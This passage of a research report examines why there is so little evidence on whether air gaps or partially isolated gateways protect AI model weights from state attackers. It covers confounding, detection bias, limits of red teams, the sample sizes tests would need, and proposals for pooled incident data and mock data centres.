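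Incident counts also mix very different attackers. If 995 of 1,000 yearly incidents are ordinary crime and five are state attacks, a measure that stops 90% of the crime and none of the state attacks will reduce the total by almost 90%. A government could truthfully report that figure, but an AI company could not use it to estimate protection against OC5 operations.

Serious breaches are more relevant than total incidents, but they are too rare for a comparison over a few years. Singapore's civil service was separated for about three and a half years, from May 2017 to November 2020. If a government averaged one serious breach every five years and separation had no effect, it would still have a 50% chance of no serious breach in a period that long (e^(−3.5/5)). It would need about 15 years without one to reject "no effect" at the usual 5% level.

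Comparing different organisations over the same period avoids some of these problems, because the organisations operate under the same reporting laws and face similar attackers. In 2017 and 2018, Singapore's civil service had network separation and its hospitals didn't, and the large breach happened in the hospitals. When the government checked its other systems, it found no sign that the same attackers had breached them. This fits Teo's view that separation would have helped. However, the attackers wanted the Prime Minister's medical records, which were in SingHealth's database, so they might have targeted SingHealth however well it was protected.

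Introducing separation in stages could give better evidence. Singapore moved its officials to network separation in groups over about a year, so an analyst could have compared separated offices with similar ones not yet separated. The hospital pilot allowed a direct comparison of isolated browsing with separation, because a few departments tried isolated browsing while most employees stayed on separation. Six months is long enough to count ordinary infections and measure how long patients wait. But if a serious breach happens once every five years, the expected number in six months is only 0.1, even if the pilot covers every hospital. To measure protection against strong attackers, the researchers would have to test both groups with red teams.

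## Why is there so little comparative data on the strongest attackers?

The strongest attackers strike too rarely for researchers to wait for enough cases to compare. RAND's OC5 class covers only a handful of operations, and their targets vary widely. A fair comparison would need dozens of such operations against similar networks, some air-gapped and some partially isolated.

Most state operations also stay secret. The national security officials RAND interviewed said most of the operations they knew of had never become public, and there are presumably others they didn't know of. The public cases are a biased sample because they include only attackers that somebody noticed and was willing to talk about.

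This bias can make an air gap look more or less protective than it is. Suppose that states attack 50 networks of each kind and steal data from 20 partially isolated ones and 10 air-gapped ones. If 30% of the thefts from partially isolated networks become public, partly because gateway logs help reveal them, but only 10% of the thefts from air-gapped networks do, a researcher will count six partially isolated victims and one air-gapped victim. The air gap will seem to cut the risk by five sixths, when it really halves it. If the owners of air-gapped networks investigate more thoroughly and the percentages are reversed, the researcher will count two partially isolated victims and three air-gapped ones, and the air gap will seem to increase the risk.

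Estimates of detection time, which output limits depend on, have the same problem. Suppose ten intruders get into similar networks. Defenders find six of them after 100 days on average, and the other four leave unnoticed after three years. The published average will be 100 days, but the average stay for all ten is about 500. A line slow enough to make a theft take 200 days looks safe if intruders are found after 100, but all four of the unnoticed intruders would have had time to finish.

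### Results that stay with the owners

The organisations that test sensitive networks rarely publish what they find. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), tests US weapons and military networks under realistic conditions. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it supported more than 70 cyber assessments that year, including some at every major military command, and gave the classified results to the owners of the networks or missions.

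Some of those results would help compare partial isolation with an air gap. In nine of the assessments, teams tested the physical security of secure facilities, and at several sites they found weaknesses that could give an intruder access to the networks inside. Physical entry is one of the main ways across an air gap, but the public report doesn't include a success rate or identify which networks were isolated. Experiments with the Joint Fires Network, a military network, helped it get approval for a cross domain solution, which is a high-grade filtered gateway. The public report doesn't include measurements of how well that gateway withstood attack.

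This secrecy is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. AI companies have the same reason for it, and they also have customers to reassure. Some owners don't allow outside tests at all. In its fiscal 2022 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, DOT&E complained that the Pentagon's contracts with commercial cloud companies didn't let the office independently test the companies' infrastructure, even though the Pentagon was moving classified data there. Academic researchers have far less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

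### Isolated systems differ in other ways

Even with complete records, an analyst couldn't measure the effect of an air gap simply by comparing the theft rates of air-gapped and partially isolated networks. Organisations tend to put air gaps around their most valuable systems, which also have more guards, better-vetted staff and more determined enemies. In the following invented example, the air gap halves the risk for both high-value and low-value networks.

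| | High-value networks | Low-value networks | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | 90 thefts from 900 (10%) | 1 theft from 100 (1%) | 91 thefts from 1,000 (9.1%) |
| Partially isolated | 20 thefts from 100 (20%) | 18 thefts from 900 (2%) | 38 thefts from 1,000 (3.8%) |

The totals make the air gap look more than twice as dangerous as partial isolation, because states badly want to enter most of the air-gapped networks. An analyst could correct for this by comparing networks that attackers want equally, but only the attackers know how much they want each one.

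Ordinary security data have the same problem, which statisticians call confounding. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of which defences are associated with fewer or less costly incidents in real organisations. They note that financial firms invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks, because attackers target them more. In one of the studies, 69% of ransomware victims who used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those who didn't. A login check can't restore locked files, so the victims who used one probably paid less often because they were better run in general.

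A company's size can also hide the effect of its defences. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* likewise shows that simple correlations between security and harm can be spurious, and proposes a causal model that separates the underlying factors.

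### Attackers choose their targets

Strong attackers also pick which networks to attack. Suppose a state considers 100 air-gapped networks, sees a plausible way into ten, attacks those and gets into five. Its success rate per attempt is 50%, although 95 of the 100 networks were never breached. An analyst who sees only the attempts will greatly underestimate how much the air gap protects. If the state instead avoids the air-gapped networks and steals a copy of the data from a supplier, the air gap will have a perfect record even though it didn't keep the data safe.

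Woods and Seymour describe a study that didn't account for how attackers choose vulnerabilities. Its researchers picked 200 software vulnerabilities at random and checked them against four imaginary companies. The companies were exposed to 137 of them, and a basic set of British government-backed controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, presumably the most useful ones, so the controls' real success rate is likely to be well below 98.5%.

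A defence's measured value can also fall sharply when the attackers are more determined. A study of Google accounts found that login checks tied to a user's device let through 6% of phishing attacks but 24% of targeted ones. Few of the people behind the targeted attacks are likely to have had the resources of an intelligence service.

### Why red teams can't replace a state

Red teams could supply some of the missing cases if they could work the way a state does. DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report describes a large gap between what advanced attackers can do and what military red teams could imitate. The teams had limited tools and too few top operators, and private companies were hiring away experienced ones with high salaries and remote work. The teams also had too little time, since exercises and tests typically lasted one or two weeks, whereas an OC5 operation lasts years.

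Exercise rules made the attacks still less realistic. Commanders put their training goals first and seldom allowed effects that would put real pressure on staff. Much of the intelligence about how foreign states attack was too highly classified for the test teams to imitate those attacks fully. In at least two commands, red teams couldn't break into the headquarters' network or move around in it, even when the organisers gave them access. The networks may have been well defended, but these failures are weak evidence that a state would have failed too.

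By fiscal 2025, the number of assessments had grown from 49 to more than 70, and six longer campaigns gave red teams more time on the networks. But DOT&E found that the teams were having more trouble getting into the networks and staying there, and wrote that they needed more resources. Commands allowed limited effects but were still wary of anything that might disrupt training. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, calls for more trained red teams and realistic target networks.

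The office has also lost staff, according to Government Accountability Office findings reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. After an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, DOT&E also removed 90 weapons programmes from its oversight list, some because they had been cancelled or merged. These findings concern weapons testing in general and don't show whether the cuts affected cyber red teams.

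A weak red team will underestimate the risk of theft, and it can also make partial isolation look better than it is compared with an air gap. Let q again be the attacker's chance of having a working exploit for any given program, as in the earlier zero-day example. One exploit defeats the open design, two defeat the partially isolated one, and none can cross the air gap. The chances of theft are then q, q² and 0, so

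protection retained = (q − q²) / q = 1 − q

A red team with q = 0.2 would find that partial isolation retains 80% of the air gap's protection. Against a state with q = 0.9, the same gateway retains only 10%. Real attackers can also use bribes and removable drives, but the example shows why an analyst can't assume the ratio holds for stronger attackers.

### How many tests would be enough?

Even a red team as good as a state's would have to make many attempts. If n independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

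(1 − p)^n = 0.05

| Attacks, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So a system that has survived five attacks could still lose its data to nearly every second one.

Comparing two designs takes more attempts. A conventional test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. For true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attacks needed on each design is approximately

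n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The safer two designs are, the more attacks it takes to find out which is better. Telling a 50% attack success rate from a 25% one takes about 55 attacks per design, telling 20% from 10% takes about 200, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300.

Small comparisons can mislead. If attackers succeed 20% of the time against partial isolation and 10% of the time against an air gap, 20 attacks on each should produce about four successes against partial isolation and two against the air gap. But there is a 25% chance that the air gap will do no better than partial isolation in the test.

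Estimating the protection retained also requires results for the open design. If attackers succeed against it 80% of the time, the true value in this example is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 86%. The estimate's margin of error would be about 10 percentage points with 200 attacks on each of the three designs, and about 30 points with 20 attacks on each.

If each attack were a full OC4 operation costing $10 million, 200 attacks on each of two designs would cost $4 billion. AI agents could make hundreds of attempts over a network far more cheaply, but they would test only network attacks.

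All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. But a red team tends to reuse its tools and habits, so 59 failures by one team may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent failures. Suppose 20 teams make ten attempts each, and the correlation between results from the same team is 0.3. Statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 attempts provide only as much evidence as about 54 independent ones. The defenders can also break the assumption by fixing whatever the last team exploited, because the next team then attacks a different system.

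### Can anyone measure security?

Some researchers doubt that better sampling would be enough. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to express security in numbers, sorting them by their assumptions and by how they had been checked. It found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Littlewood's proposal to measure an attacker's effort and McQueen's unvalidated formula for time to compromise both date from those years. Verendel's later thesis, *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, adds that decision-makers don't always handle such numbers rationally, but also argues that the methods can be improved.

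Mathematical proof doesn't remove the doubt. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, points out that attackers keep finding flaws even in systems with proofs of security. Woods and Seymour quote Herley and van Oorschot's explanation, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, that a proof about a mathematical system protects a real one only if the link between the two is equally rigorous. Likewise, the arithmetic for output limits is exact for a line capped at 400 KB per hour but useless if the building has a second line that nobody knows about.

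Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can refute a claim that a defence is necessary, because people can observe a breach but can never observe that a system is secure. To refute the claim that only an air gap can protect a model's weights, someone would have to point to a system that is secure without one. Ten years without a breach behind a gateway wouldn't be enough, because a breach could still happen later. However, a single theft from an air-gapped system would refute the claim that an air gap is sufficient.

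Herley warns that lists of "necessary" defences only get longer, because a newly discovered attack can add a measure but no observation can justify removing one. Nobody can rank the measures by importance, either. RAND's experts also found it easier to agree on a list than on a ranking.

Claims that a defence improves security can be hard to refute. If air-gapped and partially isolated networks suffered equally few thefts, a supporter of air gaps could answer that no state had tried hard enough, or that thefts were too rare to reveal the difference. Either answer might be correct. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a defence should make an observable difference. A condition such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough.

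A testable claim might be that a particular team, with six weeks and a fixed set of exploits, will get a 100 GB test file past the gateway at least twice as often as across the air gap. Equal success rates over 200 attempts on each design would be strong evidence against that claim, but they wouldn't establish how the designs compare against a stronger team.

Herley's argument also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. They often don't when model weights are stolen, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. If nobody notices the theft, even the claim that an air gap is sufficient is hard to refute outside a test.

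*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a post on security specialist Adam Shostack's Shostack + Friends Blog, partly defends measurement. It argues that Verendel's hypothesis, that numbers can correctly represent security, is too broad to be a fair test. Nobody can correctly represent a person's health in numbers either, but doctors measure many useful things about it. Likewise, the time needed to send 1 TB over a capped line is worth knowing even though it isn't a complete measure of security.

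### What insurance data can and can't show

The best evidence from real organisations is about criminals. In 2021, Woods and Böhme concluded that current evidence couldn't show which defences effectively reduce harm. Woods and Seymour made more progress in 2024 by adding studies from insurers and security companies, which know about incidents that never become public. They found that the size of an organisation's attack surface best predicted security incidents, followed by how quickly it installed security updates. In one study, firms that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim.

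This somewhat supports isolation, since closing connections is one way to shrink an attack surface. But firms file insurance claims for losses they notice, such as those from ransomware, and a state that quietly copies a model's weights may never trigger a claim. Eleven of the 18 studies also came from industry and had no conventional peer review.

Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure, which Woods and Seymour call the searchlight effect. Many of the studies use external scans of organisations' internet-facing computers. These scans can't detect an air-gapped network and reach only the outer side of a gateway, so comparing the two designs would require the owners' cooperation.

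### Proposals for better data

*Counting the costs* (2025), a report from the American think tank Atlantic Council, describes the same problem in cybersecurity as a whole, where governments can't say how secure systems are or which policies work best. Woods and Seymour want public agencies to turn incident reports into a database that researchers can use. They see an opportunity in a 2022 US law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure.

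Reports of state attacks would probably have to stay confidential, but an agency could still pool them and publish totals. It would need to record failed attacks as well as thefts, and the number and type of networks at risk. Combining separate lists could also help estimate how many attacks nobody has detected. Suppose AI companies report 12 intrusions, intelligence agencies know of 20, and eight are on both lists. The agencies then know of two thirds of the companies' intrusions. If their 20 are also two thirds of all intrusions, the total is about 30, six more than the 24 on the two lists. This assumes that the lists are independent and that all intrusions are equally easy to find. The stealthiest are probably missing from both lists, so the true total is likely to be higher.

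Shared test sites could reduce confounding. An organisation could build one network, fill it with dummy weights and test it with an ordinary connection, a capped gateway and no connection, keeping everything else the same. It could randomise the order for each red team so that learning doesn't favour one design. With no real secrets or military training at risk, the teams could use riskier methods and the organisers could publish more of the results.

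A suitable site may already be in preparation. According to an undated profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the group behind the SL5 standard is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. The group wants to show how these companies could protect their data centres against states by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists working prototypes among the project's goals, along with enabling companies to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Neither organisation reports any test results or a planned comparison with partial isolation.

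A mock data centre would be best suited to measuring attacks over the network. It would not have long-serving employees with debts or grudges, or a mobile hotspot that an engineer set up years ago and forgot. Researchers would still have to estimate the risk from insiders and forgotten connections using records from real organisations, which are the hardest to get.
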